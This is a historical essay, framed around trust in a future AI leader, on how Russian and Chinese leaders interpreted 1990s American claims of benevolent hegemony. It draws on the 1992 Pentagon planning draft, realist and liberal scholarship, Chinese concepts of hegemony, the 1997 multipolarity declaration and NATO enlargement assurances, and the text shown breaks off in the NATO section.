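# How Russia and China read American claims of benevolent hegemony after the Cold War, and what that suggests about promises from a democratic AI leader

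## What Americans claimed about their own power in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States was the only country that could fight a large war anywhere in the world. Political scientists call this distribution of power unipolar. The Cold War world was bipolar, and a multipolar world has several great powers of similar weight. Through the 1990s, influential Americans inside and outside government argued that their country's predominance served other nations as well as their own, and that other nations would accept it because American intentions were good. This claim is best known as "benevolent hegemony". Hegemony means one state's predominance over others. American writers often use the word neutrally or with approval, while Chinese officials use "hegemonism" to condemn domination and interference by a strong state, whatever motives it professes.

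Leaders in Moscow and Beijing heard the claim and then watched two decades of American policy, from the enlargement of the American-led NATO military alliance to the wars in Iraq and Libya. Their conclusions bear on artificial intelligence because the United States and its companies lead in the most capable AI systems. If that lead grew very large, Russia and China would have to decide how much to trust an American promise not to abuse it.

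The American lead of the 1990s was greater in arms than in wealth. *Choosing Primacy*, a study of declassified records by the historian Hal Brands (2018), puts the United States' share of the world's military spending at roughly 35 to 40 per cent late in the decade. The country held that share while its own military spending fell to about 3 per cent of GDP, because most other countries cut faster. *The Unipolar Moment*, by the columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990), puts its share of world output at between 22 and 26 per cent, about what it had been for most of the century. In the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the United States sent nearly 550,000 troops and its partners sent 270,000. The partners also contributed $53.8 billion towards an American bill of $61.1 billion. According to Brands, officials in Washington came away from the war believing that other countries wanted them to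 lead.

### The unipolar moment and the Pentagon's draft

Krauthammer first set out the idea in a lecture in September 1990, a few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait and more than a year before the Soviet Union dissolved. He thought great powers equal to the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so". Most commentators expected power to spread sooner, to Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a diminished Soviet Union. Krauthammer argued that economic strength did not automatically bring political influence, and cited Germany and Japan, which had kept out of the Gulf crisis. He thought the unipolar moment might last only a decade if Americans ruined their own economy, and three or four decades if they did not.

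Benevolence plays a small part in Krauthammer's version. He argued from prudence that small hostile states were about to acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction, that only the United States could disarm them, and that the alternative to unipolarity was chaos. Americans should therefore lead, "unashamedly laying down the rules of world order" and enforcing them. In the Gulf, he wrote, the United States had acted essentially alone and recruited "a ship here, a brigade there" to make the action look collective. He called this pseudo-multilateralism, explained it as a concession to American voters who like to see a UN resolution, and granted that the Iraqi government had seen through it. Russia and China both hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. An official of either country who took Krauthammer at his word would have concluded that the United States would respect the veto only when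 it chose to.

Krauthammer was a journalist, but officials in the Pentagon's policy office under Paul Wolfowitz reached similar conclusions. In 1991 and 1992 they drafted the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that tells the armed services what to plan and budget for. On 18 February 1992 Dale Vesser, one of the officials in charge, circulated a near-final text under the heading *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment*. Its first objective, as reprinted in the magazine MERIP under the title *One World, No Rivals* (1992), was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival", on former Soviet territory or elsewhere, that posed a threat on the Soviet scale. The United States would therefore try to keep any hostile power from dominating a region rich enough to support a bid for global power, namely Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or Southwest Asia.

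The draft proposed to prevent rivals from emerging through reassurance as well as force. American leadership was to offer an order that would convince potential competitors they did not need a larger role "to protect their legitimate interests". Outside defence, Washington would take enough account of "the advanced industrial nations" to discourage them from challenging it. It would also keep the means of "deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". The same countries were to be both reassured and deterred. In effect, the offer was that their interests would be safe under American leadership, so they would not need great power of their own, and that the United States would make sure they did not get it. The value of that offer depends on who decides which interests are legitimate. The advanced industrial nations were Japan and the West Europeans,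 and the draft contained no comparable commitment to Russia or China.

A recipient who wanted a public debate gave the draft to the New York Times, which put it on the front page on 8 March 1992. The next day the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992), described it as a decisive rejection of calls to share power with other countries. Senator Joseph Biden called it a Pax Americana. The administration then backed away from it. On 11 March the New York Times reported, in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*, that the Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams denied that Washington minded other nations gaining in prominence and said it wanted only to stop "a hostile superpower". President George H. W. Bush let it be known that he had neither approved nor read the draft. By May the New York Times was reporting that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking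 new superpowers.

In 2008 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the working papers as *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival*. They show Lewis Libby, a deputy of Wolfowitz, softening the language by replacing "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership". But Wolfowitz privately assured the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, that the finished revision was "still a rather hard-hitting document which retains the substance you liked". Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office had produced the February draft, recalls in *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, a memoir extract in The National Interest, that Cheney had called that draft "brilliant". Cheney published the revised strategy in January 1993, in the administration's last weeks, and the press hardly noticed.

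Brands concludes that the officials who complained about the draft disliked its language and the leak, but almost none disliked the strategy. He calls the removal of the "new rival" sentence a distinction without a difference, since the published version still committed the United States to keeping "hostile nondemocratic powers" from dominating key regions. The change surely mattered for Germany and Japan, because the February text had seemed to count them among the possible competitors and the later one did not. It made very little difference for China, and its effect on Russia depended on what sort of country Russia became.

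Bill Clinton's campaign staff had mocked the draft, but his administration, which took office that month, kept most of its content. In September 1993 the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, described the United States as the dominant power of the era and said it would act with others where that advanced its interests and alone when that served its purpose. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted the aim of "full spectrum dominance". That year, after China fired missiles near Taiwan and Clinton sent two carrier groups, the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that "the premier military power in the Western Pacific is the United States."

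### Benevolent hegemony

The phrase "benevolent hegemony" comes from *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, by William Kristol and Robert Kagan (1996), two conservative writers who thought Clinton was doing far too little. The paper defined a hegemon as a leader with "preponderant influence and authority over all others in its domain", said the United States already was one, and urged Americans to keep it so for as long as possible. It argued that peace depended on American power and that most of the major powers knew this. The Europeans and the Japanese, it said, worried about American withdrawal, not American domination. It also argued that a very large military lead would be cheap in the long run, because countries such as China or Iran would see that they could not compete and would not try. Critics had complained that the United States spent more on defence than the next six powers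 together. Kristol and Kagan replied that this was good for the world, proposed adding $60–80 billion a year to a budget of about $260 billion, and suggested making the disparity official policy, as Victorian Britain had when it kept a navy the size of the next two combined.

All of Kristol and Kagan's evidence that others welcomed American power came from allies. When Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin jointly denounced "hegemonism" at a summit that April, Kristol and Kagan advised readers to take this as "a compliment and a guide to action". They also wanted a strategy for "containing, influencing, and ultimately seeking to change the regime in Beijing". The benevolence they described extended to allies, to people living under dictators and, on their account, to the Chinese public, but not to the Chinese government. An official in Beijing who understood the essay correctly had good reason to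 be alarmed, and a clearer explanation would not have helped. The official could not know, however, how much influence the essay had. Kristol and Kagan held no office, but they were writing in the leading American foreign-policy journal, in an election year, for the party out of the White House.

In *The Present Danger* (2000), an essay in The National Interest, Kristol and Kagan answered the objection that an America so pleased with its own power would make enemies. They wrote that foreign resentment came from "the inescapable reality of American power" and had little to do with arrogance. Even if the United States were more polite, fought no more wars like the one over Kosovo, and never mentioned human rights in China, they argued, it would still block Chinese ambitions in East Asia and remind Russians of how far their country had fallen. In their view, it could end the resentment only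 by giving up its power. They did not think the resentment was dangerous, because they believed that Russia and China distrusted each other too much to join forces and that the Russians wanted to join the West.

This argument is serious, and it can be tested. If resentment follows power, Russian and Chinese attitudes should have tracked the size of the American lead and responded only weakly to particular American acts. If conduct matters, attitudes should have shifted after those acts, and more so in the country affected.

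Kristol and Kagan were not consistent about this, though. A little further on, they attributed the absence of an anti-American coalition partly to the moral content of American policy, which gave other nations less to fear. The two statements are compatible if good conduct keeps resentment from producing an alliance but never removes it. But Chinese leaders would hardly have seen the policy they recommended as good conduct. They listed Beijing with Baghdad, Belgrade and Pyongyang as places where the United States should work for a change of regime, and towards hostile tyrannies in general they wanted "not coexistence but transformation". They also described the 1990s as a decade of American retreat and "moral and strategic disarmament", a description that probably few, if any, Russian or Chinese officials would have recognised.

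### Two academic explanations of the quiet

Scholars were puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States. The realist school of international relations holds that no government can rely on another's guarantees, so weaker states should band together against the strongest. The political scientist John Ikenberry sets out this expectation in *Getting Hegemony Right*, an essay in The National Interest. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist of the time, accordingly predicted that other great powers would soon rise and restore the balance. *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article in International Security, describes this as the prevailing view throughout the 1990s.

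In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that the winner of a great conflict can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. To build a lasting order, it must calm weaker states' fears that it will bully or desert them. It does this by joining alliances and organisations whose rules and procedures make it harder to act alone, and by giving its partners a say before it decides. Democracy helps because foreigners can watch how the government debates its policies and can lobby it. The strong state gives up some freedom of action now in exchange for willing cooperation later, when it may be weaker. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. It is a far more careful claim than Kristol and Kagan's, because other countries only need to see that the institutions hold, even if they doubt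 that Americans are good.

The argument fits Germany and Japan well. It fits Russia and China much less well, since NATO's procedures gave neither a vote. Either could bind Washington only through the Security Council, which Krauthammer had treated as a disguise for American power. Ikenberry himself came to think the restraint could fail. According to *Summer Reading*, a Council on Foreign Relations review of his book *Liberal Leviathan*, he concluded that the George W. Bush administration had proposed to run the world while exempting the United States from its rules.

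William Wohlforth's "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999) argued that the American lead in economic, technological and military strength was so great that trying to match it would be hopeless for decades. He added that potential challengers lay close together in Europe and Asia, an ocean away from the United States, so one that armed heavily would frighten its neighbours first, and they would turn to Washington. His explanation did not depend on American restraint. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, pointed out that since Krauthammer's essay the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia's decline had sped up and Japan had stagnated.

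Ikenberry and Wohlforth expected much the same calm for different reasons. If Ikenberry is right, rivals stay quiet because they are at least partly reassured, and they will start to resist if the institutions weaken. On Wohlforth's account, they stay quiet because resistance would fail, and they will resist once the power gap closes, however well the United States has behaved. Nobody can tell from a government's inaction alone whether it is content or waiting.

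### American critics

Many Americans, and not only those on the left, rejected the doctrine when it appeared. The historian Walter McDougall, an admirer of Ronald Reagan, answered Kristol and Kagan in *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997), a paper for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He called benevolent hegemony "a contradiction in terms" and argued that a self-righteous bid for it was bound to push rivals into open hostility and make allies nervous. He thought American diplomacy had done best when it opposed German and then Soviet attempts at hegemony. He also drew a distinction, which Kristol and Kagan had blurred, between promoting democracy to weaken an aggressive enemy and making an enemy of an authoritarian country because it was slow to adopt American values. Reagan had done the first, but the programme, as applied to China in 1996, looked to McDougall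 like the second.

In 1999, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington criticized the way American officials talked about their country's power as much as he criticized their policies. According to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, titled *A Superpower's Hubris*, he accused them of boasting of "American power and American virtue" and lecturing other countries on the universal validity of American institutions. He thought the unipolar moment had already passed and that officials were acting as if it had not.

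McDougall's forecast contradicts the one in *The Present Danger*. He expected the crusade to create hostility that American power alone would not have. Looking back, Brands sides mostly with the advocates of primacy, because no concerted coalition formed against the United States in the following quarter-century and the states on Russia's western edge feared abandonment more than domination. This is a fair reply to predictions of general resistance, but it does not address the narrower prediction about rivals, because the countries that Brands counts as attracted to the United States are mostly allies or countries that hoped to become allies.

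### Why a sincere promise can fail to persuade

Even if every American official who claimed benign intentions in the 1990s was sincere, foreign governments might still have had sound reasons to disregard those claims. Scholars of international politics have developed several concepts that explain why.

One is the security dilemma, in which a government's steps to protect its own country make another country less safe, and the other government responds in kind. If a government moves troops to the border because it fears an invasion, its neighbour sees the troops and calls up its own reserves. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive, because each sees the other's weapons more clearly than the other's motives.

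A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still suit the promiser later, or because breaking it will be impossible. Promises to the weak often lack this credibility. A victor who offers rebels an amnesty for handing over their rifles has less reason to honour it once he has the rifles. The 1992 Defense Planning Guidance was meant to avoid this kind of commitment. The National Security Archive's papers show that Libby inserted a sentence about the options "a future U.S. president" would need to act when other countries were slow. An American planner would consider this ordinary prudence. But because a democracy regularly changes its leaders, other countries would take it as notice that today's assurances do not bind the next president.

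Cheap talk is a statement that a government gives up nothing by making, so governments with good and bad intentions are equally likely to make it. The standard example is "We have no designs on your territory," which a government planning to attack next month would also say. Most American claims of benevolence were cheap talk, whether or not they were true.

A costly signal is an act that a hostile government would be less willing to take than a benign one. Scrapping landing craft, for example, is a greater sacrifice for a state that plans to invade the island across the strait than for one that doesn't, so it is evidence of peaceful intent. A large defence budget is expensive but isn't evidence of good intentions, because a government bent on domination would pay for it just as gladly. The strongest point in favour of Ikenberry's theory is that accepting rules that really constrain the strong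 is likewise a smaller sacrifice for a government that means to behave well.

### How to tell what a government believes

Russian and Chinese leaders may have seen American primacy as a threat, or they may only have found it useful to say so. The evidence comes from their public statements, private records and conduct. The history of the Pentagon draft shows, on the American side, how each kind of evidence can mislead.

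Public statements are plentiful and their dates are known, and a leader who repeats one for years faces some consequences for abandoning it. But each statement is aimed at an audience. When Pete Williams denied that the United States minded other countries becoming more powerful, he was talking to allied governments and to voters in an election year. A Russian president who protests against NATO may be talking to nationalists in his own parliament, or trying to get more in return for a concession he has already decided to make.

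Private records come closer to what officials believed, because officials have less reason to perform for one another, though they still have some. Wolfowitz had reason to reassure his superior when he told him that the revision kept "the substance you liked". Heads of government are still bargaining when they talk without the press present. The picture is further distorted by which records survive and are released. When the National Security Archive obtained the 1992 drafts, the Defense Department had blacked out passages that the New York Times had printed sixteen years earlier, along with names of countries that the department itself had published in 1993. The material was harmless, and the American government was relatively open. Chinese Communist Party records from the same years are mostly closed to historians, so much of what outsiders know about private Chinese views comes from people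 who chose what to pass on in memoirs, interviews and leaks.

Conduct is the hardest evidence to fake because governments have to spend money and give up other opportunities to act, but one act can fit several beliefs. A country may build missiles out of fear, out of ambition, or to keep a factory open. Inaction is even more ambiguous, as the disagreement between Ikenberry and Wohlforth shows. Russia's armed forces shrank through the 1990s because the state had run out of money, and they would have shrunk whether or not the Kremlin trusted the United States.

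## The answer from Moscow and Beijing: a multipolar world

Neither Russia nor China could match American military power in the 1990s, so they answered the claim of benevolent hegemony mostly with words. Their leaders said the world was becoming multipolar, that this was good for everyone, and that no country should seek hegemony. Chinese officials had by then been condemning hegemony for a quarter of a century, using a word that was far older.

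### What hegemony means in Chinese

The Chinese word *baquan*, usually translated as "hegemony", means the power of a *ba*, a lord who dominated the other states of ancient China by force while a weak king kept the throne. The philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, contrasted the *ba* with the true king. In James Legge's Victorian translation of the *Mencius* (*孟子*), the *ba* is "the leader of the princes", who uses force and "makes a pretence to benevolence", while the true king rules by virtue and really is benevolent. Mencius adds that people whom the *ba* has subdued submit because they are too weak to resist, not in their hearts.

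A reader who knew this passage would have heard "benevolent hegemony" as a confession. Kim's *Hegemonic Rule* (2019) explains that in the Confucian tradition, the way of the hegemon is commonly seen as the opposite of the Kingly Way, which relies on virtue and ritual. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic, still used this contrast in 1924, when he told a Japanese audience to choose between serving "Western hegemony" and defending the "Eastern kingly way" (quoted in The American Spectator's *'All Under Heaven'*).

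This may matter less than it seems, because Kristol and Kagan were writing in English, where hegemony can also mean leadership that the followers accept. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, distinguishes this meaning from domination and concludes that Chinese leaders who denounce hegemony are certainly rejecting domination. But Kristol and Kagan had also proposed changing the regime in Beijing, which could not be described as accepted leadership in either language.

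Wang Jisi's *Multipolarity Versus Hegemonism* (2008) is the best guide to the modern political usage. Wang, who then headed the main institute of American studies in Beijing, wrote the essay for a conference that Samuel Huntington held at Harvard in November 1997, and later added events up to May 1998. It therefore records Chinese opinion from before the Kosovo war. Wang set out to describe the official line and the arguments among specialists, using speeches, ministry handbooks and policy journals but no private records.

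Wang shows that Chinese officials accused both superpowers of hegemonism in the 1970s. Mao's government divided the world into three, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the First World, their richer allies as the Second, and the developing countries, including China, as the Third. Deng Xiaoping, then vice-premier, told the UN General Assembly in 1974 that both superpowers were "vainly seeking world hegemony". By then China was cooperating with Washington against Moscow. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China had both promised not to seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and to oppose any other country that did, by which they meant the Soviet Union.

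Chinese officials later applied the word to Vietnam for occupying Cambodia, to Iraq for invading Kuwait and, in May 1998, to India for testing nuclear weapons. They insisted that they were condemning a policy, not a country, and that a government could clear itself by changing the policy. But the accused country was usually one with which China was quarrelling, and Chinese officials never applied the word to China, even though it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

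An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the term refers to the type of power a state uses, not the amount, and that its meaning did not change when the main target moved from the Soviet Union to the United States. Wang's evidence supports the first claim but not the second. He writes that in the 1970s and 1980s the word referred mainly to a strong state's military domination of a region or the world. By the 1990s, Chinese writers were using it in a more political sense. Wang quotes a military scholar's definition that puts interference "in other countries' domestic affairs" ahead of military aggression.

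This change made the benevolent part of American policy the most threatening part to Beijing. In August 1995 Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, warned that hostile Western forces had never stopped trying to "Westernize" and "divide" the country. Wang lists the dangers Chinese leaders feared: a Taiwan that declared independence with American backing, political dissent inspired from abroad, and separatism in Tibet and Xinjiang. American officials who promised to spread democracy and defend human rights thought they were offering reassurance, but Chinese leaders heard a description of how the Communist Party might lose power. They would have found the promise more alarming if they believed it was sincere.

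Kristol and Kagan's claim that resentment follows power rather than conduct does not fit the Chinese record well, at least for public statements. Wang found that Chinese attacks on hegemonism softened when relations with Washington improved and hardened when they worsened, peaking in the summer of 1995, after Washington gave a visa to Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui. American power did not rise and fall with relations in this way. Chinese suspicion of Washington may have been steadier than the public statements, though. Godwin, in *China as Regional Hegemon?*, traces it to the quarrel that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He writes that its core was a belief that Washington meant to hold China back and keep Taiwan separate, whatever it said about wanting a strong and prosperous China.

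Chinese writers also made claims about their own country that resembled Kristol and Kagan's claims about the United States. One official interpreter of Deng Xiaoping's thought, whom Wang summarises, argued that China was a peaceful country, so a stronger China would help to prevent war. This argument did not claim hegemony for China, but it did rely on China's benevolence, and foreigners had no better reason to believe it than the American version.

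### Waiting for the other poles

Chinese analysts predicted a multipolar world before Beijing made it a policy. Wang recalls a popular saying in China after the Soviet collapse, that the Cold War had left one superpower dead and the other seriously wounded. Two Chinese publishers had published Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, which many people read as a prediction of American decline. Joseph Nye's *Bound to Lead*, which argued the opposite, appeared in a translation with limited circulation. The Gulf War did not change the Chinese view. American officials had seen in it a demand for their leadership, but Chinese analysts noted that the allies had paid most of the bill and concluded that America could no longer afford its own wars.

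By 1997 events were not bearing out the forecast, and some Chinese specialists, including Wang, said so in print. They pointed out that the American economy led in computing, telecommunications and finance, and that no other economy seemed likely to overtake it. Others expected the United States to remain the only superpower for another ten or twenty years, and thought that a larger NATO and a closer alliance with Japan had strengthened its position. The foreign ministry found a formula that allowed for these views. It said that the world currently had "one superpower, several great powers", and that multipolarity was the long-term trend.

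Yong Deng, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, covers the period up to the end of the 1990s in *Is There a US Global Strategy?* (2000). He reports that Chinese leaders privately conceded the call for multipolarity was "out of touch with reality". His source is a Hong Kong magazine, so the report is hearsay, though it is consistent with the published debate.

Yong Deng observed that most American analysts thought the Clinton administration had no clear grand strategy and contradictory policies, while Chinese analysts saw a coherent plan for global domination. Much of his evidence comes from after the Kosovo war, when Chinese opinion had hardened, but Wang had already reported a general perception in China that NATO's enlargement and the strengthened alliance with Japan were connected parts of an American design to dominate the world. This belief is a serious obstacle to reassurance,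 because people who hold it will take the reassurance as part of the plan.

Even so, the prevailing advice in Beijing was to avoid a fight. After Western governments imposed sanctions in 1989, Deng Xiaoping warned his colleagues not to antagonise the United States by trying to lead the Third World. China should "hide our capacities, and bide our time". Officials avoided calling the United States an enemy and spoke of "hostile forces of the West" instead. The economic reasons, according to Wang, were that Japan and the United States were China's largest economic partners and that China needed their markets, investment and technology. China was growing rich within the existing trading system, so it made little sense to treat that system as an enemy.

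The advocates of accommodation could also point to American conduct. Every administration since Nixon's had assured China of its goodwill, and, according to an article on China-US Focus, the United States had done more than any other power to help China modernise. It had opened its markets, supplied capital and technology, and trained Chinese scientists and lawyers. This help was stronger evidence of goodwill than words alone, but weaker than a sacrifice would have been, because Americans also profited from the trade. Chinese leaders also suspected that contact with the West was a means of undermining the Party, a strategy they called "peaceful evolution".

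The public argued over the same question. *China Can Say No*, a nationalist bestseller of 1996, called for coalitions with Russia, France and even Japan against American hegemony. Two years later, *China Does Not Want to be 'Mr. No'* argued that China was in no position to oppose the West. According to a paper from the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank, political elites received both books well. Wang told his Harvard readers that foreign-policy professionals did not take the nationalist books very seriously. He may have been right, but he also had some reason to reassure Americans.

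### From Kozyrev to Primakov

Russia adopted the same vocabulary after first trying to join the West. Andrei Kozyrev, who was Boris Yeltsin's foreign minister until January 1996, hoped to bring Russia into the West as one democracy among others. If that had worked, Russia would have belonged to the group of countries that America led. Yeltsin replaced him with Yevgeny Primakov, the head of the foreign intelligence service. Primakov thought that Russia should act as a great power in its own right, cultivate China, India and the Middle East, and cooperate with Washington when their interests coincided. He called the goal a multipolar world. Within four months of Primakov's appointment, Yeltsin and Jiang jointly denounced hegemonism.

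Yeltsin was president throughout, so the change did not require a new regime or ideology. It came during the argument over NATO's enlargement, but domestic politics could also explain it. The Communists had come first in the parliamentary election of December 1995, Yeltsin faced a presidential election in June, and Kozyrev was unpopular. Yeltsin would have had a reason to dismiss him even if he had trusted the Americans completely.

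Russians gave different explanations of the new policy when Jiang visited Moscow in April 1997. Vladimir Averchev, a member of parliament quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West*, said the visit would balance a foreign policy that had until recently leaned heavily towards the West. Russia might have wanted that balance whatever it thought of the United States, because it has a long border with China. Alexander Yakovlev, of Moscow's Institute for Far Eastern Studies, told the same newspaper that Russia would "never be an equal partner for the West" and should look for other allies. He was complaining more about Russia's status than about any danger to it, so an American promise not to attack would not have answered his complaint.

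### The declaration of April 1997

On 23 April 1997 Yeltsin and Jiang signed the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World* (1997), and their ambassadors then had it circulated at the United Nations. In it the two presidents promised to promote "the multipolarization of the world" and declared that no country should "seek hegemony, engage in power politics or monopolize international affairs". They said every country had the right to choose its own path of development without interference. They opposed "bloc politics" and expressed concern about attempts to enlarge military blocs. They also wanted the Security Council to be stronger and peacekeeping operations to go ahead only with its decision and the consent of the countries concerned. Because Russia and China could each veto Council decisions, this would have given each of them a say over American interventions.

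They mentioned neither the United States nor NATO, and said that their partnership was "not directed against third countries". They did not promise to defend each other, spend money together or set up a joint staff. The closest they came to an obligation was saying that they intended to consult regularly about United Nations business and to coordinate "in the light of prevailing circumstances", which committed them to very little. They also praised the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics that Moscow dominated, as an important source of stability, which suggests that they objected less to hegemony in Russia's own neighbourhood.

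The firmest part of the document concerned the border. Russia, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had agreed on military confidence-building and on reducing their forces in the border area. Moscow and Beijing had nearly gone to war after border clashes in 1969, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that the new treaty would limit troops within 62 miles of their 2,700-mile frontier. These limits required each side to give up some military freedom, which made them a stronger signal than the language about friendship. Yeltsin and Jiang recommended the agreements as a model for other regions. When the two governments wanted to reassure each other, they chose reciprocal limits on specific forces, whereas Kristol and Kagan had recommended a very large and lasting American lead.

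Russian officials played down the rest. Vladimir Rakhmanin, of the foreign ministry's China desk, said the purpose was to "even out relations" and that Russia would not confront the United States on every issue. Yeltsin's spokesman called talk of counterbalancing blocs "vicious and counterproductive". Yakovlev was blunter. He thought Russia and China were "playing each other as cards" in their dealings with Washington. A month later Yeltsin signed a cooperation agreement with NATO.

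### Talk or balancing?

Political scientists later argued about whether all this amounted to resistance. Almost all agreed that Russia and China had done little hard balancing, which means building up arms or forming alliances against a stronger state. Some proposed that the two were practicing "soft balancing", in which weaker states use diplomacy, institutions and economic measures to obstruct a stronger one.

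Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, tested this idea against four more ordinary explanations: that governments wanted money, had security problems in their own region, disagreed with a particular American policy, or wanted support from voters at home. They argued that a policy counts as balancing only if it has some prospect of shifting real power or constraining the United States, and if leaders are willing to give up something else they value for it. They accepted that the Russian-Chinese partnership was in some respects the best case for soft balancing, but judged that it did not qualify. The two countries' 2001 friendship treaty provided for consultation but had no mutual defence clause, and neither country had damaged its relations with Washington to help the other. They also observed that talk of balancing is often useful to governments and requires little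 of them.

The arms trade was harder to dismiss. By April 1997 Russia had sold China more than 40 Su-27 fighters, several batteries of anti-aircraft missiles and at least two submarines, and was negotiating the sale of two destroyers. Brooks and Wohlforth attributed the sales to the desperation of Russian industry. Defence factories were producing less than a third of what they had made in 1992, and in 2001 only a tenth of defence firms received orders from the Russian state. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that Moscow would want to sell just as much even if America cut its defence spending by two-thirds. Russia also tended to sell better weapons to India than to China, which some Russian analysts saw as a hedge against Beijing.

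This convincingly explains why Russia sold the weapons, but it is less convincing about why China bought them. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that China was responding in part to American military support for Taiwan, but they set this aside because China had wanted a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949. That long-standing aim doesn't explain why China bought the weapons when it did. Talks about the destroyers were under way a year after Clinton sent two carrier groups towards the island, and it would be surprising if the two were unconnected.

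Pape (2005) took the other side in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, in the same issue of International Security. He argued that major powers were in the early stages of balancing, using institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He warned that this could lay the groundwork for hard balancing if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral military policies, and he advised it to give up the systematic use of preventive war. His argument depends on American conduct under Bush, so it does little to explain the 1997 declaration.

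T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), also in that issue, dates the behaviour somewhat earlier, since the first of its two cases is Kosovo in 1999. Paul thought the other major powers had given up hard balancing because they did not fear for their existence as sovereign states. In his view, they saw American power as constrained by the country's democratic institutions, its domestic politics and, "above all", the nuclear weapons that some of the other powers possessed. If Paul is right, the calm of the 1990s depended less on trust in American intentions than on the ability to retaliate. His account fits fear of invasion better than it fits the fears Wang described, since nuclear weapons are no defence against dissidents or a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

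Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger case about the 1990s, because the partnership required almost no sacrifice from its members. But they were explaining the two governments' actions, not their beliefs. A government that deeply distrusted the United States and followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to bide its time would have acted in much the same way.

The partnership did become more substantial as China grew. FPRI's *Partners or Rivals* (2025) says that since the late 1990s both countries have moved from endorsing multipolarity to promoting it, particularly through the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the BRICS group of large non-Western economies. In May 2026 they issued another *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Xinhua), which cites the 1997 declaration by name. Defense Priorities' *Assessing the China-Russia quasi-alliance* (2026) still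 describes the relationship as less than a full alliance, but warns that American policy could turn it into one.

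## NATO enlargement and the assurances given to Moscow

When Yeltsin and Jiang complained in April 1997 about attempts to enlarge military blocs, they meant NATO, which was about to invite Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. Russian officials had objected in private for almost four years, and American officials had reassured them throughout. Both governments have since released records of many of these conversations, along with memos their officials wrote at the time, so historians can compare what Americans told Moscow with what they were planning.

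### What Gorbachev heard

At the start of 1990 the Soviet Union had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany and, as one of the victors of 1945, a legal say in whether the two German states could unite. James Baker, the American secretary of state, went to Moscow on 9 February to win Mikhail Gorbachev's consent. He asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or inside it with an assurance that the alliance would move "not one inch eastward". Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone was unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The National Security Archive, which published the documents in 2017, describes Baker's assurance as part of a "cascade of assurances" about Soviet security that Western leaders gave during 1990 and into 1991.

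Gorbachev got a narrower assurance in writing. The treaty of September 1990 on German unification kept foreign NATO troops out of the former East Germany but had no provision on countries further east. Two months later he signed the Charter of Paris, which recognised "the freedom of States to choose their own security arrangements". Meanwhile one of his deputy foreign ministers, Yuli Kvitsinsky, was pressing Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia to sign treaties that would have stopped them from joining any other alliance, but they refused. If Soviet diplomats had believed that the West had already promised to keep these countries out of NATO, they would have had less need of the treaties.

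In 1990 Washington wanted a united Germany in NATO and wanted NATO to remain Europe's main security organisation. It had no plan to admit Poland or Hungary. A year later NATO was still discouraging applicants. According to the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* (2018), the alliance's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told a delegation of Yeltsin's allies in mid-1991 that he and 13 of the 16 member states opposed expansion, and that he would tell the Poles and Romanians so. In March 1992, however, Wörner told the Poles in Warsaw that NATO's door was open.

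He may have been sincere both times. The Soviet Union and its alliance, the Warsaw Pact, had dissolved in the months between, and a description of current policy is not a promise to keep it. But anyone in Moscow who had read the delegation's report now knew that such a description could stop being reliable within months.

### Yeltsin and the Partnership for Peace

Yeltsin himself reopened the question in Warsaw on 25 August 1993, when he and Lech Walesa, the Polish president, issued a communiqué that seemed to accept Poland's right to join NATO. Officials in Washington called the communiqué a "green light". Yeltsin later said he had expressed only "understanding", in line with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which leaves every country free to choose its alliances. Kozyrev and the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, immediately began trying to talk Yeltsin out of the position he had taken in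 Warsaw.

The remark encouraged Lynn Davis and Stephen Flanagan of the State Department. In early September they gave the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, a calendar for enlargement that began with the Central Europeans and ended in 2005 with Ukraine, Belarus and Russia itself. They thought Moscow might agree to it. They also wrote that NATO's challenge over the next generation was "containing and coopting Russian power", and compared this to the alliance's earlier integration of West Germany, though a Russian reader would probably have fixed on the word "containing".

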